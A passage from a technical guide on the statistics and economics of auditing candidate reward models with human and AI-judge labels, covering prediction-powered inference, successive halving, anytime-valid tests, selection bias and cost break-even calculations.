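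The benchmark score can still serve as a prior, an estimate the team makes before the audit and then updates. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on the benchmark. In the team's past audits, on-policy differences averaged half the benchmark difference, with a standard deviation of 4 points around that. The prior is then a lead of 1 point, give or take 4. Combining it with the human estimate of 5.6 points, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, gives a lead of about 4.7 points with a standard error of 1.7. The prior adds as much information as 23 extra labels would.

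The result depends heavily on the assumed 4 points. If the team had assumed 1 point instead, the combined estimate would have dropped to 2.0, and the benchmark would have outweighed the audit. Benchmark scores often don't rank the best reward models correctly, so a wide prior is safer.

A team with many past audits can estimate the prior from the data. Empirical Bayes methods fit a line relating benchmark score to on-policy accuracy across all the candidates, then pull each candidate's estimate towards it, most strongly where labels are few. Three finalists alone are too few to fit a useful line. This shrinkage usually lowers the average error, but Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that it can make the confidence interval for any single estimate unreliable.

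### The limit on what a judge can save

However many pairs the judge labels, the saving has a ceiling. Dorner and colleagues prove that a cheap yes-or-no verdict can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For verdicts of this kind, no other unbiased method that labels a random sample does better than PPI with the best λ.

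They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so such a judge can save at most half the labels. The theorem applies well to reward models because a finalist and an AI judge do the same task of picking the better response. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the finalist could save up to three quarters of the labels. But a judge that much better than the finalists would be an obvious candidate for the reward model itself, unless it were too slow or expensive to use in training.

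For the difference between two closely matched finalists, the ceiling is easy to calculate. Suppose that each is right on about half of the discordant pairs, and that the judge is right on a share a of them, whichever finalist is correct. The correlation is then 2a − 1, and the largest possible saving in labels is (2a − 1)²:

| Judge's accuracy on discordant pairs | Largest saving in human labels |
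|---|---|
| 65% | 9% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 64% |

A judge therefore needs to be about 85% accurate on discordant pairs to halve the labelling. These pairs are probably harder than average, since two good reward models disagree on them, so a judge that is 85% accurate across all pairs may be much less accurate on these.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If A is right on 80% of the discordant pairs, a judge that always sides with A agrees with people 80% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which pairs A gets wrong. High agreement also doesn't make the judge safe to use alone. With 85% agreement, its estimate of a model's score can be off by 15 points in either direction, so it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart. Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking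 models a few points apart would require agreement above 99%, unless the team knows more about the judge's errors.

In their experiments on MMLU and on expert-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two in all but one case. The exception was strong judges evaluating Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts consistently helped. The gain then slightly exceeded two for another model weaker than the judge, but stayed below two for models close to the judge's level.

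### Savings in practice

Recent studies have tested these methods on several kinds of data, though not on audits of reward models.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many items people should label when the judge also costs money. With a fixed labelling rate and λ = 1, the best share is

√[(c_g / c_h) × M / (V − M)].

Here c_g is the cost of a judge's verdict, c_h is the cost of a human label, V is the variance of the human labels, and M is the judge's mean squared error. For yes-or-no verdicts, M is the share of items on which the judge disagrees with the human label. If M is close to V or larger, people should label everything.

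Choosing a better judge can save more than fine-tuning the labelling rate. In the worked example, M is 0.18 and V is 0.23. If a judge's verdict costs a hundredth as much as a human label, people should label 19% of the discordant pairs, which reduces the total cost for a given precision by only 13%. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of pairs instead of 82%, people should label 9%, and the cost would fall by 46%.

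The team can also use active label selection, in which a person is more likely to label a pair when the judge is less certain about it. If the judge gives A's choice a probability g of being better, the ideal chance of labelling the pair is proportional to √[g(1 − g)], capped at 1. A pair with g = 50% is then about five times as likely to get a label as a pair with g = 99%. To keep the estimate unbiased, a correction from a pair that had a 20% chance of selection counts five times.

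Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 points, active selection needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive labels alone. When they kept only the comparisons where the judge was most or least certain, active selection needed about 50%, but its advantage over labelling at a fixed rate was much larger.

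These savings are probably higher than an audit with human labels would achieve. The "expensive" labels were majority votes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap judge was a small model the researchers had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. They also took the settings for the labelling rule from comparisons between other models. When they instead estimated the settings from 200 fully labelled examples, the gains were smaller. Those 200 labels might use up a small audit's whole budget. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the judge still helped, but active selection was little better than labelling at a fixed rate.

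Emmenegger and colleagues studied 72 small evaluation tasks at once. Each task compared a language model's answers to election questions under two descriptions of the user, such as a Democrat and a Republican. People rated how similar the answers were in meaning, giving five ratings to each of 40 pairs of answers per task, or 14,400 ratings in all. The researchers used GPT-5-mini as the judge.

Their method uses the other 71 tasks to learn how the judge's scores map to human ratings, then corrects the result with labels from the task in question. This narrowed the confidence intervals, especially when labels were scarce. The researchers prove that the mapping can improve on ordinary PPI only if the relationship is nonlinear, because λ already accounts for a linear one. A yes-or-no verdict has only two values, so its relationship to human ratings is always linear, and an audit would need graded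 scores from the judge to benefit. It would also need related comparisons, perhaps from earlier audits.

The study also shows that tuning λ on very few labels is risky. In a test where GPT-5-mini provided the true scores and GPT-4o-mini was the judge, intervals based on small samples were too narrow and missed the true value too often. Fixing λ at 1 made them miss less often and barely increased the error, as long as the translation from the other tasks was good.

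Gao and colleagues applied PPI to the difference between two systems, which is closest to what an audit measures. They used six machine-translation datasets with human scores for 11 to 17 systems each, and repeatedly drew samples of 20 to 200 labelled inputs and 800 unlabelled ones. PPI consistently detected differences more often than human scores alone. Relying only on an automatic metric was unsafe, since intervals from GEMBA alone, a metric based on a language model, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time instead of 95%.

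With plenty of unlabelled inputs, the share of human labels that a metric saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and metric score differences. Gao and colleagues compare metrics by averaging this over all pairs of systems, and their rankings differ substantially from those based on how well each metric orders whole systems. A team should therefore choose an AI judge by its correlation with human labels on discordant pairs rather than by its reputation for ranking language models. But a small pilot estimates the saving only roughly. If the correlation is 0.5 on 50 pairs, the true saving could be anywhere from about 7% to 47%.

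The study also found that the standard test could give too many false alarms with small labelled samples. A permutation test, which compares the observed result with results from randomly flipping the signs of the differences, was more reliable.

Much larger gains appear in Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, which combines several cheap signals, including judge scores, the model's own confidence and disagreement between judge prompts. If a share π of the items has human labels and the signals explain a share R² of the variation in correctness, the gain is

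1 / [1 − (1 − π)R²].

With R² = 0.5 and a tenth of the items labelled, this is 1.8. The reported gains range from 2.7 to 11.0, but they are for estimating a single model's accuracy within categories such as difficulty level, on benchmarks such as MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to the difference between two models but don't test it, so these gains are a poor guide to how many labels an audit would save.

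### Errors in the human labels

All these calculations assume that the human labels are correct. If labellers instead pick the wrong response in a random 20% of pairs, and A is right on 62.5% of the discordant pairs, A agrees with the labels on only 57.5% of them. A true lead of 5 points then looks like a lead of 3, and the number of labels needed rises from 124 to about 350. An error rate e multiplies the apparent difference by 1 − 2e and the number of labels needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², so even a 10% error rate raises that number by more than half.

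The team can estimate the labelling error rate e from how often two people agree when they label the same pairs. If both people make errors independently at rate e, they agree on (1 − e)² + e² of the pairs, which is 82% when e is 10% and 68% when e is 20%. The team should measure agreement on discordant pairs, where close calls are probably more common.

A majority vote of three labellers cuts a 20% error rate to about 10%, but it uses labels inefficiently. Detecting the 5-point difference would take about 600 labels, three on each of 200 pairs, compared with 350 if each pair were labelled once. Finding more discordant pairs takes only computing time, so it is usually better to label each pair once, apart from the sample used to measure agreement. Several labels per pair make more sense when prompts are scarce. Emmenegger and colleagues had only 186 questions per task and wanted each item's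 average rating to be reliable enough to treat as the truth.

The AI judge can also be inconsistent. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when rerun with random sampling turned on. Averaging several runs is cheap and produces a graded score, which is more useful for PPI than a single verdict.

More labels don't correct errors that are all in the same direction. If labellers prefer long answers regardless of quality, and A does too, the audit will be biased towards A however many pairs they label. PPI can't detect this because it treats the human labels as the truth. One remedy is to use crowd workers as the cheap judge and have experts label a small random sample. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit then applies to the crowd workers, whose labels add little if they are less accurate than the model being evaluated.

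### Several pairs from one prompt

The sample sizes above also assume that the pairs are independent, which is rarely true of pairs from the same prompt. A reward model that scores one pair of answers to a tax question wrongly is more likely to get other answers to that question wrong too. If the team takes m pairs from each prompt, and the values of d for two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of c, the variance of the estimated difference rises by a factor of

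1 + (m − 1)c.

With four pairs from each of 155 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the 620 pairs are about as informative as 326 pairs from separate prompts. Ranking four responses to a prompt gives six pairs, but these share responses, so their correlation is likely to be higher.

The simplest solution is to take one pair from each prompt. If there are too few prompts for that, the team can average d over all the pairs from each prompt, counting agreed pairs as 0, and calculate the standard error from the prompt averages. A team that uses an AI judge should also choose whole prompts for human labelling, so that pairs from one prompt don't end up in both the labelled and unlabelled samples.

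## Choosing finalists and dividing the labelling budget

Each extra finalist adds discordant pairs to label and another chance of picking the wrong reward model by accident. But any candidate the team drops after the benchmark might have been the best. The right number of finalists depends on how closely benchmark scores track quality in use.

### A rule for the cut

Suppose a team will certainly keep the candidate with the highest benchmark score and is deciding whether to keep one that scored lower. If benchmark score and downstream quality jointly follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the chance that the lower scorer is really the better of the two is

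Φ(−ρg / √(2(1 − ρ²))).

Here g is the gap between their benchmark scores, in standard deviations of the whole pool's scores, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

The formula follows from modelling each candidate's standardised quality as ρ times its benchmark score plus independent scatter with variance 1 − ρ². If two candidates' scores differ by g, the higher scorer leads in quality by ρg on average. The lower scorer is better when its scatter exceeds the higher scorer's by more than ρg, and the difference in scatter has variance 2(1 − ρ²).

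| Gap in benchmark score (g) | ρ = 0.87 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 40% | 46% |
| 1 | 11% | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | under 1% | 14% | 33% |

If the pool's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the top row corresponds to a gap of 4 points. The first column uses the correlation that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-16 sampling. The last column uses a correlation closer to their PPO results when the most heavily sabotaged reward model is excluded.

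The team can drop every candidate with less than, say, a 10% chance of being better than the leader. In a typical pool of twenty, the top and bottom scores are about 3.7 standard deviations apart. At ρ = 0.87, the cutoff is 1.0 standard deviations below the leader, which keeps about four candidates. At ρ = 0.6 the cutoff is 2.4 below, which keeps about fourteen, and at ρ = 0.3 it is 5.8 below, which keeps all twenty. With a weak correlation, the team has no good reason to drop anyone based on the benchmark, and the number of finalists depends on what it can afford to label.

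The benefit of keeping more finalists also depends on ρ. In a pool of twenty, the benchmark leader's expected quality is about 1.6 standard deviations above average at ρ = 0.87, but only 0.6 at ρ = 0.3. The best of the benchmark's top four would average roughly 1.8 at ρ = 0.87 and 1.4 at ρ = 0.3, and the best of all twenty would average 1.9 at either value. A perfect audit of four finalists would therefore add only about 0.2 standard deviations at the higher ρ, but about 0.8 at the lower. A standard deviation of quality can be a small difference in practice, though. Malik and colleagues' nine sound, matched reward models produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of one another.

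ρ should come from the whole pool, because g is measured on the pool's scale. The formula already allows for restriction of range, so using the lower correlation among finalists would count the effect twice. The formula also assumes that each candidate's scatter is independent of the others'. Two reward models trained on similar data probably share some errors, which makes a reversal less likely than the table suggests.

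The formula has a more serious problem when the relationship between benchmark score and policy quality differs for some candidates. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, the Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark but trained poor policies, so the formula would have underestimated the better candidates' chances. A team should check the candidates' lineage and training prompts before applying the rule. It should also try several values of ρ, since published correlations come from few reward models and can change a lot when one is removed.

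### High correlations and different top fives

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, faced the same difficulty at an earlier step, when choosing which language model to turn into a reward model. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same preference data, and tested them on the original RewardBench. The best base model of a given size beat the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, by 3% to 14%. The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so a way to predict the best base models with less compute would have been valuable.

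They tried 33 standard benchmarks of the base models' own abilities. Some had correlations of 0.8 or more with the reward models' scores, but the top of the rankings still differed. To measure this, Ahrabian and colleagues counted how many of the top k models on a benchmark were also among the top k reward models:

coverage = (number of models in both top-k lists) / k.

They kept for comparison only the benchmarks with coverage of at least 0.4 for the top five and 0.7 for the top ten. Even among these, they judged the overlap near the top too low for choosing a model.

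This is expected if scores are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.8, two rankings of 40 models should share only about three of their top five. A team that kept only one or two candidates would often miss the best one.

Ahrabian and colleagues fitted a formula that combined two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters. The formula raised the overlap by an average of 18% across the top five to ten, compared with the single benchmark that had the highest correlation. They fitted the final formula to the same 40 models on which they measured the overlap, so the gain would probably be smaller on new models.

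The study predicts RewardBench accuracy, which is only a proxy for performance in use, so it resembles the two-stage design but does not test it. It does suggest screening with several benchmarks that measure different abilities. Adding another general reward-model benchmark to RewardBench 2 would help less, because Malik and colleagues found that such benchmarks rank reward models in nearly the same order.

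### Equal shares and successive halving

The team has to divide its labels among the finalists only when it audits best-of-N picks or the outputs of briefly trained policies. The simplest plan for B labels and k finalists is to give each finalist B/k.

Successive halving, also called sequential halving, spends more on the finalists that do well. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced the method, which *FIESTA* later used to choose among language-processing models. With B labels and n finalists, it works as follows:

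1. Round log₂ n up to a whole number, and plan that many rounds.
2. Divide the budget equally among the rounds.
3. In each round, divide that round's labels equally among the remaining finalists.
4. Rank the finalists on all their labels so far, and drop the lower half.
5. Repeat until one finalist is left.

With eight finalists and 800 labels, there are three rounds of about 267 labels:

| Round | Finalists | New labels for each | Total for each so far | Labels spent so far |
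|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 33 | 33 | 264 |
| 2 | 4 | 66 | 99 | 528 |
| 3 | 2 | 133 | 232 | 794 |

The last two finalists get 232 labels each, compared with 100 under equal shares. Six labels are left over because of rounding.

How much successive halving helps depends on how far apart the finalists are. Suppose the best finalist's picks beat a random response 75% of the time, the runner-up's 70%, and the other six finalists' 60%. Dividing the labels equally would identify the best finalist about 77% of the time. By a rough calculation, successive halving would do so a little over 80% of the time. It compares the last two finalists more precisely, but it drops the best one in the first round about 5% of the time, because a win rate from 33 labels has a standard error of about 8 points.

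Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used successive halving to choose settings for machine-learning programs, stopping the worst training runs early. The method typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than the baseline methods. We can't expect a gain of that size from an audit, because it starts with a few finalists that have already passed a screen.

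In theory, too, successive halving is mainly useful for narrowing down large pools. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove how large a budget is enough for each method to find the best of n options. If the runner-up is the only close rival, this budget is proportional to n for equal shares and to about 4 log₂ n for successive halving, with the logarithm rounded up. The budget for halving is smaller only when n is above 20. These are worst-case guarantees, so halving can still do better with eight finalists, as in the example.

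A team that hasn't fixed its budget can start with a small one, run the whole procedure, then double the budget and run it again with the old labels included. Jamieson and Talwalkar note that this uses at most twice the budget that would have been enough.

### More labels for close contenders

Successive halving drops half the finalists in every round, even if fourth and fifth place are almost tied. Other methods use the scores to set how many labels each finalist gets. They come from research on best-arm identification, where a gambler tries to find the slot machine, or arm, with the highest average payout. Karnin and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. In one, the gambler has a fixed number of plays and wants the best chance of finding the right arm. In the other, the gambler chooses a confidence level and plays until reaching it.

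Successive elimination solves the second version. The team labels outputs from all the remaining finalists and calculates a confidence interval for each. It drops a finalist once the top of that finalist's interval falls below the bottom of the leader's. The University of Washington lecture notes *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* prove that the number of labels each losing finalist needs grows roughly as the inverse square of its distance from the best. A finalist 5 points behind the leader therefore needs about 16 times as many labels as one 20 points behind.

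This puts most labels where the choice is hardest, which isn't always where they are most useful. If two finalists are 1 point apart, choosing the worse one does little harm, but showing which is better could take thousands of labels. If they are equally good, a method that continues until one is shown to be better may never stop. The team should set a maximum labelling budget and decide in advance what difference is too small to matter.

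In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of targeting close contenders when ranking ten language models. They simulated human preferences with a reward model and gave each method 10,000 comparisons. Choosing pairs of models uniformly identified the best model with the required statistical confidence in 38% of trials. A targeted policy, which used 90% of its comparisons on pairs that included a model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best, succeeded in 52%. Adding an AI judge's predictions to the targeted policy, using a version of prediction-powered inference, raised this to 74%.

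Targeting distorts the averages unless the analysis corrects for it. Sargent and colleagues weight each comparison by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in active label selection. Under a policy that favoured the current top five models, they tested intervals designed to contain the true score difference 90% of the time. For the worst-covered pair of models, the intervals contained it 88% of the time with the weights and 40% without them. Standard prediction-powered intervals almost always missed the true difference for the worst-covered pair.

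Each label in that study compared two language models. In an audit on shared pairs, one label can distinguish between several reward models. The team can also focus on close contenders without random selection, by dropping the finalists that are clearly behind and then labelling only the pairs on which the rest disagree. In the earlier example of three finalists, dropping one cuts the labels needed from 30 to 20 for every 100 scored pairs.

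### Checking results before the audit ends

If the team drops finalists during labelling, it has to look at the results more than once. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the team fixes the number of labels in advance and tests once. With each extra look, the team is more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked their ranking 200 times along the way. Two standard methods made at least one false claim in 30% and 51% of runs. With a single planned check, the same methods erred in under 4% of runs, so the repeated checks caused the high error rates.

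A group-sequential design deals with this by planning a few looks at the data and using a stricter significance threshold at each. With two equally spaced looks, testing at 2.9% each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Anytime-valid tests allow a look after every label.

The usual way to build an anytime-valid test is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money. Whenever finalists A and B disagree, the gambler stakes a quarter of the current capital on A. The capital is multiplied by 1.25 if the label favours A and by 0.75 if it favours B. When the finalists are equally accurate, the bets are fair and the capital doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The team can therefore stop as soon as the capital reaches 20 and conclude that A is better, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Statisticians call a process with this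 property an e-process.

Khosravi and Huo average five such gamblers with different stakes, because the best stake depends on the unknown difference. They run a separate test in each direction for every pair of models. Under a simple version of their rule, the team declares one of M models better than another when the average capital reaches M(M − 1)/0.05, which is 40 for two finalists and 120 for three. Their method produced a false claim in 1.6% of the runs with six tied models. The method uses only the differences between models on each item, so items on which two finalists agree leave the capital unchanged, and the team can still skip labelling them.

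The number of labels needed depends strongly on the gap between the finalists. If A is right on 75% of the discordant pairs, the capital typically reaches 40 after about 39 labels. If A is right on 62.5%, as in the earlier example of a 5-point lead, it takes about 160, compared with 124 for a fixed plan with an 80% chance of success. An anytime-valid test therefore needs fewer labels than that plan when one finalist is clearly better, and more when the two are close.

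Finalists chosen by a benchmark screen resemble a leaderboard's top twenty more than the whole leaderboard, and the top twenty are harder to separate. Khosravi and Huo used the scores of 395 language models, most of which were nowhere near the top. Identifying the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because weak models could drop out early. It took 31% when only the twenty highest-scoring models were included. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, a science test, the method had confirmed almost none of the true differences among the top twenty.

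*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to the accuracy of a single language model. It starts with predictions from a smaller model, labels the items where those predictions seem least reliable, and stops when a 95% confidence interval is 5 points wide. On three classification benchmarks, it needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard e-process. It still needed about 3,200 to 5,800 labels, while a fixed random sample of about 1,540 would give an ordinary interval of that width. A small audit has too few labels to estimate each finalist's accuracy this precisely, so it should concentrate on the difference between finalists.

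*CELEUS* also shows that a stopping rule can easily invalidate an interval. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, groups the items using the same results it uses to calculate the interval. In a simulated test, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, rather than 5%.

For an audit of 100 or 200 labels, one planned look halfway through is probably enough. The team can drop any finalist that is far behind at that point. If the remaining finalists are still close at the end, the team can pick the leader without claiming to have proved that it is better. An anytime-valid test is more useful when labels arrive slowly and each one is expensive, because the team can stop as soon as the result is clear.

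### The winner's score is too high

The finalist that scores highest in an audit usually does so partly by luck. Suppose three finalists are all 75% accurate, any two disagree on 20% of pairs, and the team labels 200 random pairs. Over many such audits, each finalist's score averages 75%, but the highest of the three scores averages about 76.9%. With eight finalists, the highest averages about 78.2%.

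If every finalist has the same number of labels, the top scorer is still the best guess despite this selection bias. But the bias can make a reward model appear to meet a minimum standard that it doesn't meet. The winning score will also tend to fall in the next audit even if the model performs just as well, and the team may blame the new policy.

Early stopping adds to the bias, because a team that stops when a lead looks convincing tends to stop when the measured lead is larger than the true one. *CELEUS* notes that an estimate that is unbiased at a fixed number of labels may be biased when the results decide when to stop. An anytime-valid confidence interval remains valid under early stopping, so the team should report it alongside the estimate.

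The most reliable remedy is to check the winner on labels not used to choose it. With a budget of 200 labels, a team might use 150 to choose the winner and the other 50 to score it on new random pairs. This estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect a reward model that is little better than chance, but not one that is 3 points below standard.

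If the team can't spare those labels, it can pull each finalist's score towards the average, as in the empirical Bayes methods described earlier. After successive halving, it can also calculate the winner's score from the last round alone. In the run with eight finalists, that score would use 133 labels unaffected by luck in the first two rounds, although the final choice still favours the luckier of the last two finalists.

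### Reusing an audit set

Reusing a labelled audit set will inflate a later reward model's score if the set's pairs are in that model's training data, as happens with a contaminated public benchmark.

The same thing can happen without anyone training on the labels. If a team tests twenty new versions of a reward model on the same 200 pairs, and none is better than the last, the highest-scoring version will appear about 4 points better than it is, given the same level of disagreement as before. If the team then starts from that version and repeats the process, it will gradually fit its reward models to the quirks of those 200 pairs.

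Anytime-valid tests don't solve this. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee covers repeated looks at a set of models fixed in advance, but not models added later. If someone uses the results to design a new candidate, the bets on that candidate are no longer fair.

One solution is to record every version the team tests and require stronger evidence as the number grows. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% over twenty comparisons, the team can test each at 0.25%. That nearly doubles the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. This correction works for versions the team planned without seeing the audit results, but it doesn't fully cover versions designed in response to them.

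Sealing part of the audit set is safer. Developers can use the rest as often as they like, while someone outside the project scores only the final choice on the sealed pairs. Once those results influence a new version, the team needs new sealed pairs. It can collect them whenever it audits a new policy, so the risk from reuse is greatest when developers keep producing new reward models while the policy stays the same for a long time.

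## When the recurring cost of an audit is worth paying

An audit costs money for every new policy, but it improves the policy only if it leads the team to pick a different reward model from the one that scored highest on the benchmark. Whether an audit is worth paying for therefore depends on how likely it is to change that choice and how much the policy would then improve.

### What each procedure costs

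Suppose a team tests N candidates, keeps k finalists, and chooses again for each of G successive policies. It can go about this in three ways:

| Procedure | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Benchmark only | Nb |
| Benchmark, then an audit of the finalists | Nb + G(F + Lp) |
| Benchmark, then a training run with every finalist | Nb + G(k − 1)(T + E) |

Here b is the cost of running the benchmark on one candidate. F is the fixed cost of an audit, mostly staff time for instructions, a trial batch and analysis. L is the number of labels, p the price of one label, T the cost of a training run, and E the cost of evaluating the trained policy. Only k − 1 runs count as extra, because the team has to train one policy anyway and can keep the best.

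Label prices range from about 8 cents to about $50. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers on about £9 an hour classified TikTok comments for 8.3 cents each, but a comment is much quicker to judge than a pair of long responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 67 cents for a comparison of two summaries, excluding the cost of training the annotators. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports ¥6.3, a little under a dollar, for a pair that three people labelled. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a typical human preference costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10. Experts who earn $250 an hour and check facts at the pace described earlier cost about $50 a label.

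The cost of a training run depends mainly on the size of the policy. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and each run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Lambert cites a 21-day reinforcement-learning run on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, for Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model. That run used automatically checked answers instead of a reward model, but it indicates the scale. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, each PPO run would cost about $2,300 and the Olmo run about $339,000.

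The next table assumes 20 candidates, three finalists, four successive policies, 200 labels per audit, a fixed cost of $500 per audit, and $100 to evaluate a policy.

| Procedure | Total for four policies |
|---|---|
| Benchmark only | $8 |
| Audits at $1 a label | $2,800 |
| Audits at $10 a label | $10,000 |
| Audits at $50 a label | $42,000 |
| Training with every finalist, 8-billion-parameter policy | $19,200 |
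| Training with every finalist, 32-billion-parameter policy | $2.7 million |

An audit isn't always cheaper than training a policy with each of the three finalists. With labels at $1, the audit costs less only if a training run takes more than about 80 GPU-hours. Runs for the 1.7-billion-parameter policies described earlier took about 14 GPU-hours, so for a policy that small, training with every finalist is cheaper. With expert labels at $50, the threshold rises to about 1,700 GPU-hours, and the team could train an 8-billion-parameter policy with every finalist for less than half the price of the audit.

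### The value of a better choice

Let d be the downstream quality finalist A would give minus the quality finalist B would give. Suppose that before the audit, the team's belief about d follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, where m is zero or positive. Without further information, the team picks A.

If the team could learn d exactly, it would switch to B whenever d was negative and gain −d by doing so. Averaged over everything d might be, the gain is

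sφ(m/s) − mΦ(−m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ, as before, the share of it below a given point. Statisticians call this the expected value of perfect information. With m = 0.5 points and s = 2 points, it is 0.57 points. The team would switch 40% of the time, and the average includes the 60% of cases in which the information changes nothing.

A real audit measures d with some error. If the error has standard deviation e, the team should move only part of the way from its prior estimate to the audit's result. Before the audit takes place, the revised estimate is itself uncertain, with mean m and standard deviation

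s² / √(s² + e²).

The team switches when the revised estimate is negative, so we can calculate the audit's value by replacing s with this smaller figure. When e = 2, the figure is 1.41 and the gain falls from 0.57 to 0.35 points.

To compare this gain with the cost of labels, the team has to put a price on a point of quality. One way is to look at what it already pays for improvements. If new training data cost $10,000 and raised the policy's average score by two points, the team values a point at $5,000 or more. Let v be that value and g the expected gain from the audit. The highest price per label at which the audit breaks even is then

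p* = (vg − F) / L.

At $5,000 a point, a gain of 0.35 points is worth about $1,750. If the audit takes 100 labels and has a fixed cost of $500, it breaks even at about $12 a label.

### From accuracy to downstream quality

This calculation treats e as the error in measuring quality, but an audit measures accuracy. A team could know exactly how accurate both finalists are on the policy's outputs and still pick the one that trains the worse policy.

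The formula can take this into account, because s²/√(s² + e²) is just s multiplied by the correlation between the audit's result and the true difference in quality. In the example, where e equals s, that correlation is 0.71. For an audit of accuracy, it is the product of two factors:

r × s_a / √(s_a² + e_a²).

The first factor, r, is the correlation between differences in true accuracy and differences in downstream quality. In the second, s_a is the typical difference in accuracy between finalists, and e_a is the audit's standard error. More labels improve only the second factor.

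The table shows the expected gain for m = 0.5 and s = 2, assuming that the finalists disagree on 20% of pairs and that their accuracies typically differ by 4 points. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy on the policy's own responses and regret under PPO. Shang and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.34 for accuracy on the training prompts, so the last column uses 0.3.

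| Labels on discordant pairs | Standard error of the accuracy difference | Gain if r = 0.65 | Gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 points | 0.17 points | 0.02 points |
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

With r = 0.65, an audit of 100 labels breaks even at $7.80 a label. The second hundred labels add only 0.02 points, so they are worth about $1.15 each. With r = 0.3, 100 labels produce a gain worth about $250, which is less than the fixed cost, so the audit would lose money even if the labels were free.

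Both values of r may be too high for finalists. Wen and colleagues' reward models covered a wide range of quality, and m already includes the benchmark's information, so r should reflect only what the audit adds. A team could estimate its own r from records of its audits and of the policies it trained afterwards, though it would need many pairs of audit and policy results.

Training with both finalists avoids the problem because the team then compares the policies themselves, though this comparison still has some noise. Lambert lists how much reasoning models' scores varied when the Olmo 3 developers repeated the same test. The standard deviations ranged from 0.16 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions, to 1.48 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Averaging several tests reduces this noise, but training the same policy with another random seed can also change the result. If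 the total error is half a point, the expected gain from training with both finalists is 0.55 points, about twice that of the 100-label audit.

For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the second run and its evaluation cost about $2,400, and an audit with 100 labels at $1 each costs $600. With r = 0.65, the audit is the best option only if a point of quality is worth between about $2,300 and $6,100. Below that range, relying on the benchmark is best, and above it, training with both finalists is best. The range is much wider for larger policies. For a run as long as Olmo 3.1's, its upper end is over a million dollars.

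### Where an audit pays

The break-even price depends strongly on how much the finalists might differ. The table below assumes, as before, 100 labels, a $500 fixed cost and $5,000 a point.

| Situation | m | s | r | Gain | Break-even price per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.26 points | $7.80 |
| Weak link to quality | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | None |
| Lineage-matched finalists | 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.13 | $1.40 |
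| New domain | 0 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.70 | $30 |

The figures for lineage-matched finalists come from Malik and colleagues' nine sound, matched reward models. The trained policies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so two policies picked at random would typically differ by about 0.55. Knowing for certain which was better would add only 0.22 points on average. Some of that spread is probably noise, and benchmark accuracy did not help rank these policies, so an r of 0.65 is generous. A team in this position can choose the reward model with the highest benchmark score and spend the audit money elsewhere.

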